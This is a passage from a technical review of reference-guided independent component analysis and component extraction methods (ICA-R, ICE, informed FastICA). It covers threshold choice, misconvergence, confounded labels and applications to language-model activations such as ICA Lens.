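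With a well-chosen threshold, the constraint selects a component without determining its final form. With the minimum set at 0.40, s₁ satisfies the constraint with a margin, so μ is zero and the reference has no further influence on w. A crude reference can therefore lead to an accurate component. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Motion artifact removal from photoplethysmographic signals*, used this method to clean up readings from a fingertip pulse sensor. Their reference was a train of rectangular pulses with the same period as the heartbeat. The output was a natural pulse wave, but it had lost its original amplitude, which they restored with a separate filter. A yes/no label is a similarly crude reference, since it marks roughly when a concept is present but not how strongly.

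*Temporally constrained ICA with threshold and its application to fMRI data* separates these roles by switching objectives. It uses the constrained objective while the component is too far from the reference, and the plain ICA objective once the component is within the threshold. However, *Identification of Homogeneous Subgroups from Resting-State fMRI Data*, which presents a method for finding subgroups of patients from brain scans, notes that high (strict) thresholds give components very similar to their references. It recommends them only where preserving the variability of the data is not a priority.

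### Why a valid threshold can still fail

The last column of the table points to another problem. A mixture of two equally peaked sources is least non-Gaussian at 45°, so a search that starts below 45° climbs to s₁, while one that starts at 60° climbs towards s₂. With a minimum correlation of 0.40, the search from 60° would reach the edge of the allowed range at 71°. Beyond the edge, μ grows and pushes w back, then μ shrinks and w climbs towards s₂ again. The process can oscillate, or settle near the edge on an output that is almost 90% s₂ by variance.

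Mi calls this misconvergence and demonstrated it in 2014 with two synthetic sources. The closeness of the reference, measured as −E{yr}, was −0.8907 to the target and −0.4166 to the other source, so with a threshold of −0.6 only the target satisfied the constraint. Some runs of the older algorithm converged to the right reading vector, near (−1.2660, 0.6481), but others converged to a vector near (0.8874, 0.1583). Multiplying that second vector by Mi's mixing matrix gives an output of 0.21s₁ + 0.97s₂, which is about 95% the wrong source. This output's correlation with the reference is 0.60, almost exactly at the threshold.

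Lu and Rajapakse showed that the target satisfies the conditions for a local optimum, and that the algorithm is stable near it. Mi objects that this does not ensure the algorithm reaches the target. The constraint only brings w into the allowed region, and from part of that region the search may move towards another source. According to Mi, the risk of misconvergence depends on the size of that part relative to the part from which the search moves towards the target. The search can converge to more strongly non-Gaussian sources from further away, so a weakly non-Gaussian target needs both a better reference and a tighter threshold.

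The wrong answer can come from the objective itself as well as from the optimiser, which Mi blames. If kurtosis is the measure of non-Gaussianity, the false output in the counterexample has a kurtosis of −1.37 and the target −1.29. The objective increases with distance from zero in either direction, so even a perfect optimiser would choose the false output over the target. The same can happen in the two-source example. At a minimum correlation of 0.40, the mixture at the edge of the allowed region scores higher than s₁ once the kurtosis of s₂ exceeds about 3.7. At 0.50, the tightest valid threshold, the kurtosis of s₂ must exceed about 6.4.

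### Restarts and reference deflation

Mi's algorithm tracks μ during the search. In a successful run, μ rises at most once, as the constraint brings w into the allowed region, and then falls to zero. If μ starts to rise a second time, w has left the region again, and the algorithm restarts. It also restarts if the curvature estimate d becomes negative, which can happen when a mixture contains both peaked and flat sources. Each new starting vector is perpendicular to all those that have failed. The rule for μ in effect adds the condition that the constraint must have no influence at the final answer. This condition excludes the false output even when it scores better.

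Mi compared the new algorithm with the older fast one on four synthetic sources, with 1,000 runs for each source. The older algorithm converged to the wrong output in 112 to 210 of the runs, depending on the source. The new one never did, though it took up to about 16% longer on average than the older one's successful runs. A majority vote over repeated runs of the older algorithm would have been enough for these four sources, but Mi reports that false outputs can outnumber true ones.

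A network's activation has hundreds of sources rather than four, so a random starting vector would have almost no correlation with the reference. A more natural starting point is the output closest to the reference. It is 27° from s₁ in the two-source example and 25° from the target in Mi's counterexample, close enough for the search to reach the right source in both cases. The search can still fail if an unwanted source is very non-Gaussian. With kurtosis as the measure, a search from this point moves towards the source with the largest product of kurtosis and squared correlation with the reference. The target has a correlation of 0.5 and a kurtosis of 3, so its product is 0.5² × 3 = 0.75. A property present on 1% of tokens has a kurtosis of about 95, so with a correlation of only 0.1 its product is 0.95, and the search would start by moving towards it instead.

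Mi also proposes a way to use a loose threshold safely, called reference deflation. If a run returns an unwanted component yⱼ, the analyst removes that component from the reference and runs the algorithm again:

r′ = r − E{ryⱼ}yⱼ

In the two-source example, if a run returned s₂, the new reference would be r − 0.25s₂, which is uncorrelated with s₂. The analyst can therefore use the mistaken run to correct the confounded labels, which would be impossible with the labels alone, but must first recognise that s₂ is not the concept. Mi writes that fewer than three runs are usually enough, even with a poor reference.

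Mi applied this method to eight channels recorded from the skin of a pregnant woman to extract the heartbeat of the fetus. Mi used one of the channels as the reference, although it also contained the mother's stronger heartbeat. The method was likely to extract two components of the mother's heartbeat first. After Mi removed these from the reference, the fetal heartbeat appeared by the third run. Mi judged the result by its waveform because there was no true fetal signal to compare it with.

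Each run of Mi's method is a separate search, so the components it finds can be correlated. The mother's two components had a correlation of 0.305, which FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, would have forced to zero. Mi also mixed four images, two of which were similar faces, and recovered all four more cleanly than FastICA did, with signal-to-noise ratios of 7 to 26 decibels compared with 4 to 15. Allowing correlated components matters for named concepts because they often occur together.

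### Thresholds that adjust, and penalties instead of thresholds

One threshold rarely suits several references at once. *Constrained Independent Vector Analysis with Reference for Multi-Subject fMRI Analysis* (Vu, Laport et al., 2023) reports tests on simulated brain scans in which the correlation between a source and its reference ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Some sources could not meet a fixed minimum of 0.5, while a minimum low enough for every source would be very loose for those with higher correlations. The paper uses independent vector analysis, an extension of ICA that separates several people's data at the same time and matches up the corresponding components.

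The adaptive method picks a threshold for each component and person from a grid of values from 0.01 to 0.99. It starts with the lowest value the component does not yet meet, which forces the correlation up. If the correlation stays below the threshold, μ grows. When μ reaches a set limit, the method switches to the highest value the component already meets, and μ falls. When μ reaches zero, the method tightens the threshold again. The threshold should end up near the true correlation between the source and its reference.

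The other method has no thresholds. It adds a penalty to the cost that independent vector analysis minimises, with this form for each person:

(λ/2) Σₙ [Σₘ≠ₙ corr²(rₙ, yₘ) − corr²(rₙ, yₙ)]

Here λ is a fixed weight, not a Lagrange multiplier. The penalty encourages each component to resemble its own reference and discourages other components from resembling it. The inner sum covers only components that have their own references, so a free component can still pick up part of a named one without being penalized. The user still has to choose λ, which Vu and colleagues tuned to 1 for the simulations and 100 for real scans.

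The real data were resting-state brain scans (fMRI) from 98 people, half of whom had schizophrenia. The team used maps of 53 known brain networks as references and extracted 60 components, which left seven for other signals such as head movement and scanner noise. The threshold-free method gave the most consistent results over 50 runs. A fixed threshold of 0.5 came second, ahead of the adaptive method, but a fixed threshold of 0.3 was less consistent than 0.5.

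A strong pull towards the same reference can make every run wrong in the same way, so consistent results may still be inaccurate. In the simulations, where the true sources were known, both new methods separated them better than the alternatives did. But the team had built those sources by adding Gaussian noise to the references, so the references were unusually good. A confounded reference would be a harder test. At s₁ in the two-source example, the correlation with the reference still increases as θ moves towards the mixture at 27°. A penalty therefore moves the answer away from s₁, but a threshold does not if s₁ meets it with a margin.

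Using either method on one network's activations poses a further problem. Vu and colleagues model the sources as Gaussian for speed and rely on correlations between people to separate them. A single dataset has no such correlations, and any set of uncorrelated components fits the Gaussian model equally well. The references alone would then have to separate the sources, unless the analyst restored a non-Gaussian objective or supplied several related datasets.

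### Closeness without independence

A more drastic simplification drops J altogether and looks for the output with variance one that is closest to the reference. This removes the threshold and the risk of misconvergence, because the answer is just the linear probe's reading vector, C⁻¹E{xr}, rescaled. Mi derives the same solution as the centre of the region that the constraint allows. In terms of the sources, the output is proportional to

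E{s₁r}s₁ + E{s₂r}s₂ + … + E{sₙr}sₙ

so each source enters in proportion to its correlation with the reference.

If the reference is uncorrelated with the unwanted sources and there are enough labels, the output is not contaminated by those sources. Confounded labels contaminate it in the same way they contaminate a probe's output. In Mi's counterexample, the reference has a correlation of 0.89 with the target, but 18% of the output's variance comes from the other source. ICA-R can remove this contamination because its objective uses the distribution of the activations as well as the labels.

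Independence can also help when the labels are clean but scarce. Suppose an activation has 768 independent sources, 3,000 tokens are labelled, and the labels have a correlation of 0.5 with the target source and none with the others. In the sample, chance will still give each of the other 767 sources a small correlation with the labels, typically about 0.02. The squares of these correlations add up to about 0.26, slightly more than the target's 0.25, so about half the variance of the output closest to the labels comes from unwanted sources. But no single unwanted source has a correlation near 0.5, so a valid threshold is easy to find. ICA-R can then refine the direction on millions of unlabelled tokens. The gain depends on the sources being independent and linearly mixed.

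### Training the separation and a predictor together

Correlation can miss a component that takes both very high and very low values on the labelled tokens. Mehta, Otto and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Multi-Trial Source Separation*, replace the correlation with a predictor that learns the relationship. Their method estimates the whole unmixing matrix W, so it separates the residual as well. It minimises the average over examples of

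ℓ₀(W, x) + λ Σₘ ℓₘ(wₘ·x, labelₘ, θₘ)

The term ℓ₀ is an ordinary ICA loss that assumes the sources have peaked distributions. Each named concept m has its own row wₘ of the unmixing matrix, and ℓₘ is the error of a predictor with parameters θₘ whose only input is that row's output. The predictor can be a linear model or a neural network. The ICA loss alone determines the rows without a label. In the experiments, each example was a recording of many time points with one set of labels for the whole recording, and the predictor received all of the component's values from it.

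At each iteration, the algorithm takes a gradient step on the predictors and then updates W one row at a time. Each row's update has a closed-form solution that keeps W invertible, which is difficult with plain gradient methods for ICA. Mehta and colleagues prove that the objective never increases if the step sizes are small enough. Under further assumptions, a slightly modified version converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, though this point may be a poor local optimum.

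They tested the effect of supervision on ten synthetic sources, three of which had labels, from 80 random starting points. Without supervision (λ = 0), a noticeable share of the runs ended in a poor local optimum. A small amount of supervision made this much less likely. Larger values of λ increased the final error in the estimated mixing matrix, which they attribute to bias from the predictors trained alongside it. They recommend λ = 0.00003. As with the closeness constraint, labels are most useful for steering the search to the right optimum, and they distort the component if they keep a strong influence there.

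The team also applied the method to recordings from eight sites on the brain of a macaque that was reaching in one of four directions. In about half of the 394 training trials, they switched off some neurons with light. One component had to predict the direction of the reach, and another had to predict whether light was used. On held-out trials, the component for the light still differed visibly between trials with and without light. Prediction accuracy varied considerably between starting points, even when the ICA loss did not. Mehta and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the best of about five runs, or training a new predictor on the finished components.

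## Separating one component from a background left mixed

ICA-R returns a reading vector, which is enough to measure the named concept. Removing the concept or changing its strength also requires a writing vector, and testing for leakage requires a well-defined residual. *Gradient Algorithms for Complex Non-Gaussian Independent Component/Vector Extraction, Question of Convergence* (Koldovský and Tichavský, 2018) describes independent component extraction (ICE), which estimates both vectors for one target component and treats everything else as a single block. The tests of ICE and the related methods below use simulated mixtures, speech and radio signals, not network activations.

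### Splitting the activation in two

ICE keeps one source of the linear mixing model explicit and adds up the contributions of all the others:

x = as + y

In the model x = as + y, a is the concept's writing vector, s is its strength, and y is the sum of everything else. The output of a reading vector w is w·x = (w·a)s + w·y. ICE requires w·a = 1, the distortionless constraint, so that the output contains s at full strength. This constraint alone doesn't remove the unwanted part, w·y.

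The residual comes from a blocking matrix B, which has d − 1 rows for an activation with d entries. Every row is perpendicular to a, so Ba = 0 and

z = Bx = (Ba)s + By = By

Koldovský and Tichavský use B = (g, −γI), where γ is the first entry of a, g is the column of the remaining entries, and I is the identity matrix. Each row scales the first entry of the activation and one other entry so that the concept contributes equally to both, then subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the concept whatever its strength. In the two-source example, a₁ = (1, 0) gives B = (0, −1) and z = −0.8s₂. Subtracting the target component directly gives a residual with all d entries, y = x − a(w·x).

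Full ICA on an activation with 768 entries has to estimate a matrix of 589,824 numbers, while ICE has only 2d − 1 free parameters, or 1,535. But ICE does not identify the sources inside the residual. If B is a blocking matrix, so is MB for any invertible matrix M, because Ba = 0 implies MBa = 0, and nothing in the model favors one over another.

Suppose the activation has a third entry and a third source with writing vector (0, 0.6, 0.8), while a₁ and a₂ have zero in the new entry. Constructing B the same way gives z = −(0.8s₂ + 0.6s₃, 0.8s₃), whose first coordinate mixes two sources. Koldovský and Tichavský note that the coordinates of z are independent only if d = 2 or in very special cases. The two-source example is the d = 2 case, where the residual z has only one coordinate.

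To find out what else is in the activation, an analyst would have to run ICA or an SAE on z afterwards. But ICE makes a weaker assumption than ICA. *Auxiliary Function-Based Algorithm for Blind Extraction of a Moving Speaker* (2020) points out that the background need not be a mixture of independent signals, as long as the target is independent of it. Anger, profanity and politics could depend on each other in any way, but toxicity would still have to be independent of all three, which is the less plausible part of ICA's assumption.

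### The Gaussian background and the orthogonal constraint

ICE chooses a and w by maximum likelihood, which requires a distribution for the target and one for the residual. Koldovský and Tichavský assume that the target is non-Gaussian and that z is Gaussian with covariance matrix C_z. They justify the second choice by the central limit theorem, since the coordinates of z are mixtures. For real-valued activations, the average log-likelihood per token is, up to a constant,

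L(a, w) = E{log p(w·x)} − ½E{zᵀC_z⁻¹z} − ½ log det C_z + (d − 2) log|γ|

The first term is high when the output follows p, the distribution assumed for the target. The next two measure how well a Gaussian fits the residual, and the last accounts for the change of coordinates.

Assuming that the background is Gaussian simplifies computation. *Block Coordinate Descent Algorithms for Auxiliary-Function-Based Independent Vector Extraction* (Ikeshita, Nakatani and Araki, 2020) shows that for a single target, the likelihood determines the whitened background only up to a rotation, and that the algorithm can skip estimating the background. But the assumption discards information. According to Koldovský and Tichavský, methods that extract one component this way can approach the best possible accuracy only if the background is Gaussian. This is doubtful for activations, because SAEs find rare, sharply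 peaked features in language models.

Another difficulty is that the formula's first term depends only on w and the others only on a. The two vectors are linked only by the constraint w·a = 1, which mismatched vectors can also satisfy. In the two-source example, w = (0, 1.25) reads s₂ exactly, and a = (10, 0.8) satisfies the constraint even though it lies less than 5 degrees from a₁. A search could therefore end with the reading vector of one source and nearly the writing vector of another. *Double Nonstationarity* (2022), which extends the method to mixtures that change over time, reports many false optima of this kind.

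The usual remedy is the orthogonal constraint, which requires zero correlation between the output and the residual. The covariance of y = x − a(w·x) with w·x is Cw − a(wᵀCw), where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. Setting it to zero gives

a = Cw / (wᵀCw) and w = C⁻¹a / (aᵀC⁻¹a)

These are the pattern formula and its inverse, which now hold at every step of the search. Each vector determines the other, and w = (0, 1.25) corresponds only to a₂.

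Early algorithms required the background to be uncorrelated with the outputs of the reading vectors as a heuristic. Ikeshita and colleagues later proved that this constraint follows from the likelihood, because the best-fitting Gaussian background for any fixed set of reading vectors is uncorrelated with their outputs. Brendel, Haubner and Kellermann (2020) derive the same condition in *A Unified Bayesian View on Spatially Informed Source Separation and Extraction*.

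However, the constraint holds only on average over the data. *Double Nonstationarity* divides a recording into L blocks. Requiring zero correlation in every block, together with w·a = 1, would give L(d − 1) + 1 linear conditions, which in general have no common solution when L is above one, so the method imposes the constraint over the whole recording instead. If the blocks of activations came from prose and computer code, for example, the target could correlate positively with part of the residual in prose and negatively in code, and still satisfy the constraint.

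### Which source the search finds

Any independent source in the activation can be s, so which one an algorithm extracts depends on where its search starts. A source's region of convergence is the set of starting points from which the algorithm reaches it.

One of the algorithms that Koldovský and Tichavský derive repeats the step

w ← w + η(a − E{xφ(w·x)}/ν)

where η is the step size, a comes from the orthogonal constraint, φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, and ν = E{(w·x)φ(w·x)}. The bracket is the difference between two estimates of the writing vector. The first uses the covariance of the activation with the output, and the second uses its covariance with a nonlinear function of the output. If the output is exactly s, and s is independent of the background, both estimates equal a and the search stops. The same is true at every other independent source.

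A second algorithm searches over a instead and computes w from it. Koldovský and Tichavský compared the two on a mixture of two Laplace-distributed sources. When the sources had equal power, the algorithms' regions of convergence were about the same size. When the target had a hundredth of the other source's power, the peak for its reading vector w was sharp, with a narrow region of convergence, while the peak for its writing vector a was broad, almost flat, and noticeably off the true value. Searching over a is therefore more likely to succeed when the target is weak, and searching over w when it is strong.

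The analyst rarely knows the target's power in advance, so the algorithm switches between updating w and updating a. It updates w if the current a is close to a direction that dominates the variance of the data, and updates a otherwise.

To test this, they generated 4,000 mixtures of six sources. The target had either ten times or one tenth the average power of the others, and each search started from the true writing vector plus a random error. An extraction counted as successful if the target contributed more power to the output than everything else combined, which is a lenient standard. The two fixed algorithms succeeded in 20–50% of cases, almost regardless of how large the starting error was. The switching version did much better, though its success rate fell slightly as the error grew, because the switching rule relies on the current estimate of a.

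When extracting one component, FastICA did very well with a Gaussian background. With a Laplace background, it found the wrong source more often as the starting error grew. Koldovský and Tichavský show that this form of FastICA is their search over w applied to whitened data, with an automatic step size. Whitening gives all the writing vectors the same length, so the target's power no longer affects the shape of the search. But the peaks of the other non-Gaussian sources remain, and an activation may have hundreds of these sources.

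### Three uses of a known direction

The analyst may have an estimate of the concept's writing vector from labels or earlier work before the search begins. They can hold that estimate fixed, start the search from it, or let it influence the search through a threshold or penalty.

If the writing vector a is held fixed, no search is needed, because the orthogonal constraint determines w. In radio and audio processing this is called beamforming, which picks out the signal arriving from a known direction. Koldovský and Tichavský mention that astronomers extract the cosmic microwave background in a similar way, treating its writing vector as known. If a is correct and the target is uncorrelated with the background, the output is exactly s.

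The direction from the confounded labels, (1.3, 0.4) or a₁ + 0.5a₂, breaks the first of these conditions. It gives w = (0.8, −0.1), as before, and B = (0.4, −1.3), and so

w·x = 0.8s₁ + 0.4s₂

z = 0.4s₁ − 0.8s₂

Each has a variance of 0.8, and 20% of that (0.16) comes from the wrong source, so the leakage is equal in both directions. The two are uncorrelated, as the constraint requires.

The error can't be detected with the labels that caused it. Between negative and positive examples, the average of s₁ rises by δ and that of s₂ by 0.5δ, so the average of the residual z changes by 0.4δ − 0.8 × 0.5δ = 0. A linear probe trained on the residual with those labels would therefore not detect the concept, even though the concept accounts for a fifth of the residual's variance. The error does show up as dependence between the output and the residual. If both sources have kurtosis 3, the squares of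 the output and the residual have a correlation of 0.24, whereas a correct separation would give zero.

An algorithm that starts from the wrong direction but is free to move can use this dependence to correct its direction. When FastICA uses kurtosis as its measure and the sources are equally peaked, each step cubes the ratio of s₂ to s₁ in the output. A ratio of 0.5 falls to 0.125 and then to 0.002, so s₂'s share of the variance drops from 20% to 1.5% and then to almost zero.

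*Semi-Blind Signal Extraction for Communication Signals by Combining Independent Component Analysis* (Wang, Huang and Zhou, 2012) shows that the search reaches the target if the target has both the largest weight in the starting direction and the largest product of kurtosis and squared weight. Similar conditions apply to ICA-R. The direction a₁ + 0.5a₂ gives a₁ twice the weight of a₂, so the search reaches s₁ if the kurtosis of s₂ is below 12. A rare property would have a kurtosis above this limit.

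A soft constraint uses the known direction throughout the search. Wang and colleagues tried a version that requires the dot product of the whitened reading vector and the whitened direction to stay at or above a minimum. With (1.3, 0.4), this product is 1 for s₁ and 0.5 for s₂, so a suitable minimum lies between 0.5 and 1. As with the threshold in ICA-R, the analyst doesn't know those values. In simulations, the search could settle on other signals when the minimum was too low, and it became unstable when the minimum was too high.

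Wang and colleagues compared all three uses on simulated radio signals from four transmitters, received by four antennas. They gave the algorithms a direction of arrival that was wrong by up to 2 degrees. As the error grew, accuracy fell quickly when the direction was fixed, but much less when it was a soft constraint or a starting point. The starting point did better than the soft constraint, both in this test and when the errors were in the antennas. This favours using a doubtful direction only as a starting point, at least where the sources are as independent as these transmitters. If the target depends on the background, a free search may move away from a good direction as readily as from a bad one.

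Brendel and colleagues replace the threshold with a penalty, treated as a Bayesian prior with a user-set weight. One of their priors penalises the squared distance between the reading vector and the known direction. Since that direction is a writing vector, a heavy penalty would bring back the 26% contamination in the two-source example, even if the direction were exactly a₁. Another avoids this by rewarding a large dot product between the two vectors.

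They also propose a prior for the residual, which penalises any dot product between the rows of B and the known direction to keep the target out of the background. How much this helps depends on how good the direction is. If a search has found the correct w₁, the orthogonal constraint alone gives a residual free of s₁. Adding the prior with the direction (1.3, 0.4) and a weight of 1 then makes s₁ account for 6% of the residual's variance. As the weight increases, this share rises towards the 20% obtained with the fixed direction.

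Ikeshita and colleagues let the analyst fix several directions, so that each reading vector has a dot product of 1 with its own writing vector and 0 with the other known ones. In their experiments, knowing the directions of all the target sources, or all but one, made the search converge very fast. For a confounded concept, fixing the confounder's direction too may not reduce the unwanted share. If the same confounding has turned that direction into (1.1, 0.8), as in the earlier example, the output becomes 1.33s₁ − 0.67s₂. The unwanted share is still 20%, but the sign of s₂ is reversed.

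### Informed FastICA

The correct reading vector, w₁ = (1, −0.75), satisfies the distortionless constraint even with the wrong direction, because its dot product with (1.3, 0.4) is 1. But the fixed-direction formula minimises output variance, so it produces 0.8s₁ + 0.4s₂, which has a variance of 0.8, instead of s₁, which has a variance of 1. Including some of the unwanted source makes it possible to suppress part of the target.

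If the error in the direction stays the same, a stronger target increases s₂'s share of the output variance. With the direction a₁ + 0.5a₂, that share is 71% when s₁ has ten times as much power and 2.4% when it has a tenth as much. Such an error could arise if the direction came from another dataset. If the error instead comes from confounded labels that shift each source by a fixed number of standard deviations, a stronger target also makes up more of the estimated direction, so s₂'s share stays at 20%.

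The formula would return w₁ if it minimised the variance of the background alone, since w₁ removes s₂ completely. That requires the covariance matrix of y, which the analyst can't observe. Koldovský, Málek and colleagues (2024), in *Informed FastICA*, approximate it with side information r, a signal that roughly indicates when the target is active. They compute a weighted covariance matrix

C_α = E{α(r)xxᵀ}, with α(r) = 1/(ε + r²)

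where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Moments when the target is strong get little weight, so most of what remains is background. The algorithm then searches over a for a non-Gaussian output, as before, but uses w = C_α⁻¹a / (aᵀC_α⁻¹a) in place of the orthogonal constraint. If r is constant, it reduces to ordinary FastICA.

Suppose the weights reduce the variance of s₁ to a fifth of that of s₂. With the same wrong direction, the output is then about 0.95s₁ + 0.10s₂, so the unwanted share falls from 20% to 1% before the search begins. The residual does not improve, because B still depends on the wrong a. Koldovský and colleagues recommend recomputing a from w with the ordinary covariance matrix, which restores zero correlation. In the example, this moves a to within 5 degrees of a₁ and also lowers the concept's share of the residual to 1%.

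The tests used simulated mixtures of five non-Gaussian sources, with side information that was half target and half noise by variance. A trial succeeded if the target had about twice the power of everything else in the output. In the hardest settings, with 100 samples or fewer or with a target much weaker than the other sources, ordinary FastICA often succeeded in less than 10% of trials, and the version with side information did significantly better. Among successful trials, its accuracy was similar to ordinary FastICA's or slightly worse, so the side information mainly helped the search reach the right source.

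A second test used 3,000 simulated recordings of two people talking in an echoing room, with each speaker as the target in turn. A speaker-recognition network provided the side information, which equalled the recording's energy whenever the target seemed to be the dominant speaker and zero otherwise. The algorithm succeeded with this information but failed without it, because nothing else indicated which speaker to extract. It did better on the quieter speaker than another algorithm that also used side information, but worse on the louder one.

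Labels on tokens could provide similar information. For a concept absent from most tokens, the simplest approach would be to compute the covariance matrix only from tokens labelled as lacking it. Confounding would limit the benefit, because tokens labelled non-toxic may also contain less anger. If selecting these tokens reduced the variance of s₂ by the same factor as that of s₁, the output would again be 20% s₂.

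## Running independent component analysis on language-model activations

Researchers have run ICA on language-model activations, but apparently always without a reference. Barez and colleagues discuss ICA on activations in their survey but mention no constrained version. ICA Lens lists steering and ICA–SAE hybrids among its *Future projects*, but no fit guided by a reference. Any estimate of how a reference would affect ICA on these activations therefore has to come from unconstrained fits and theory.

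Squires and Ravikumar note that ICA is uncommon in concept extraction, and several papers that use it borrow from brain imaging. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) treats neuron outputs like brain scans and looks for groups of neurons that activate together. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses such groups to guide pruning, and *FNF* (2026) compares them to tell whether two models belong to the same family. These last two papers use spatial ICA, whose sources are patterns across neurons instead of signals across tokens. A toxicity label has one value per token, so in spatial ICA it would have to constrain the mixing matrix instead of a source. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) fits a small number of components to models'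 output embeddings.

Barez and colleagues report that early work found ICA components no more interpretable than SAE latents. Liu and Han blame this partly on unoptimised FastICA software, and built ICA Lens to make the method practical.

### The ICA Lens pipeline

Liu and Han studied GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They took activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. For each layer they sampled a million token positions from Pile-10k, a small collection of varied text. The pipeline handles each layer separately:

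1. Divide each activation by its length (row normalisation), so that a few tokens with huge activations don't dominate the fit.
2. Subtract the mean μ.
3. Whiten the result with a matrix K, which gives z = K(x − μ), where x is now the normalised activation.
4. Run parallel FastICA from a random start. Each row w of the rotation W becomes E{zG′(w·z)} − E{G″(w·z)}w, where G is the log cosh function. The algorithm then makes all the rows perpendicular and of length one, and repeats.
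5. Check how far each row moved in the last iteration, ignoring its sign. The usual rule accepts a layer only if every row moved less than a threshold. If that fails, ICA Lens accepts the layer when the 95th percentile is below the threshold, and flags the remaining rows as unstable.
6. If the layer still fails, halve the number of components and fit again, down to a minimum of 16.

The table gives the number of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers that passed with a million activations, before any refitting. Total iterations are in brackets.

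| Convergence rule | Raw activations | Row-normalised activations |
|---|---|---|
| Every component | 2 (3,492) | 8 (3,107) |
| 95th percentile as fallback | 6 (2,954) | 10 (2,741) |

Convergence does not show that the components are right. Nine layers passed the strict rule with only 1,000 normalised activations, one more than with a million, but ICA can fit single tokens in a sample that small. A whitened activation with 768 entries has an average squared length of 768, so among 1,000 activations, a row that points straight at one token gets about 77% of its variance from that token and has a kurtosis of nearly 600. With a million activations, its kurtosis would be only about 0.6.

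Row normalisation also makes a concept's strength harder to measure. In the two-source example, tokens with s₁ = 1 and s₁ = 2 both become (1, 0) when s₂ = 0, so their difference in strength is lost. The loss should be smaller in a real activation, where hundreds of other sources keep the length steadier, but the concept's score still depends partly on the other sources present.

Refitting with fewer components can lose the concept altogether, because FastICA normally reduces the number of components by keeping only the directions with the most variance. In the two-source example, going from two components to one would leave the 27-degree line, on which both sources have equal weight. The released fits in *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* avoid this by keeping all 2,304 components in each of Gemma's 26 layers. Each layer's fit used 50 iterations, but the model card lists no convergence figures,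 so users would have to check stability themselves.

### What the components respond to

In all three models, Liu and Han found that ICA's directions were even more non-Gaussian than the decoder directions of public SAEs, while random directions were close to Gaussian. Since ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, this result confirms that the optimiser worked but gives little evidence about whether the components are meaningful.

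Human inspection is better evidence of that. Annotators examined 150 randomly chosen converged components and labeled 142, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert then wrote prompts that should or should not activate each of the 127, and judged 121 labels supported and six partly supported. Six of the eight components that the annotators could not interpret had a kurtosis between −1.1 and 1.2, which is nearly Gaussian. Liu and Han did not apply the same procedure to SAE latents or random directions, so the audit does not show that ICA's components are easier to interpret than those.

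The most non-Gaussian components tend to respond to single words. Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens a component needs to activate, and found that this number falls as kurtosis rises (rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50). A component for the word "after" in GPT-2 Small has a kurtosis of 298. In Gemma, components for immigration policy and for accusations of bad behaviour have kurtoses of 6.3 and 4.3. A concept such as toxicity is probably more like these two, and therefore harder to find by searching for non-Gaussianity.

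A named concept may also be spread over several components. Liu and Han followed the word "bank" through a paragraph that used it for both a financial institution and a riverside. They found no single component that separated the two meanings. Each use activated a different mixture of components for finance, water, buildings, sitting down and "follows 'a'".

ICA and SAEs find partly similar directions. Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the SAE decoder direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity to it. Among the audited components, the median similarity was 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the model, and the range was roughly 0.1 to 0.7. In GPT-2 Small, the best match among 30,000 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.15, so the typical match is far above chance, but the weakest matches are no better than chance. In each model's weakest match, the SAE latent was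 inactive on the text that activated the ICA component most strongly. Within a sentence, SAE latents often peak at one token, while an ICA component for finance stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check" and "cash".

### Tests with labelled concepts

Liu and Han also used SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, two of which involve labelled concepts. One of these, sparse probing, ranks components by how well they separate labelled examples, then trains a linear classifier on the best k. Because ICA scores can be positive or negative, they counted the two sides of each component as separate features. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than principal component analysis. On one Gemma layer it also beat smaller SAEs, so having fewer features to choose from does not fully explain its performance.

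The second test, targeted probe perturbation, sets the N features most associated with a class to zero and measures how much the classifier for that class changes compared with those for other classes. ICA did better than public SAEs when N was small or moderate, but SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it as N grew. According to ICA Lens (*Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*), the edit at N = 500 zeroes much of ICA's compact basis, so unintended effects increase. For GPT-2 Small, 500 features are about a third of ICA's 1,536 available component sides. Liu and Han caution that this metric is sensitive to benchmark settings, citing a 2026 audit by David Chanin, and interpret it only alongside their other results.

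These tests are the closest that published work on language models comes to ICA with a reference. They use the labels only to choose among components that have already been fitted, so if no component matches the concept well, the labels cannot improve the match.

### The search from a random start

Whether an unconstrained fit will contain a particular concept depends partly on how hard that concept is to find. Suppose that one direction v in the whitened space carries a source with kurtosis κ, and that everything else is Gaussian. Let α be the overlap, the dot product of v with the current row w. If kurtosis is the measure of non-Gaussianity, one FastICA step turns w into

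κα³v + sampling noise

before rescaling. The noise has a length of roughly √(15d/n) for n tokens and d dimensions. A random row in 768 dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√768, or 0.036. With κ = 3 and a million tokens, the useful part of the step has a length of 0.00014 and the noise a length of 0.11. The two would be equal at n = 15d⁴/κ², which is about 580 billion tokens.

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) prove in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* that FastICA, from a random start, requires on the order of d⁴ samples to find a single hidden direction in d-dimensional inputs in one step. In their simulations, FastICA never did better than a random guess with d² samples, made slow and erratic progress with between d³ and d⁴, and found the direction within a few steps with d⁴. The best efficient algorithms need only about d² samples, so most of the difficulty comes from FastICA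 rather than from the data.

For GPT-2 Small, d² is about 590,000 and d⁴ is about 350 billion. Liu and Han used a million activations, which is 1.7 times d² for GPT-2 Small and a fifth of d² for Gemma. These growth rates leave out constants, but the gap is still enormous, so it is surprising that ICA Lens finds anything.

One likely reason is that many sources in language models are much further from Gaussian than in the theory. In the estimate above, the number of tokens needed is inversely proportional to κ². The search also starts to make progress at about 15d³/κ² tokens, well before the useful part of the step matches the noise. For a property present on 1% of tokens, which has a kurtosis of about 95, that is roughly 750,000 tokens, within Liu and Han's budget. For a source with a kurtosis of 3, it is about 750 million.

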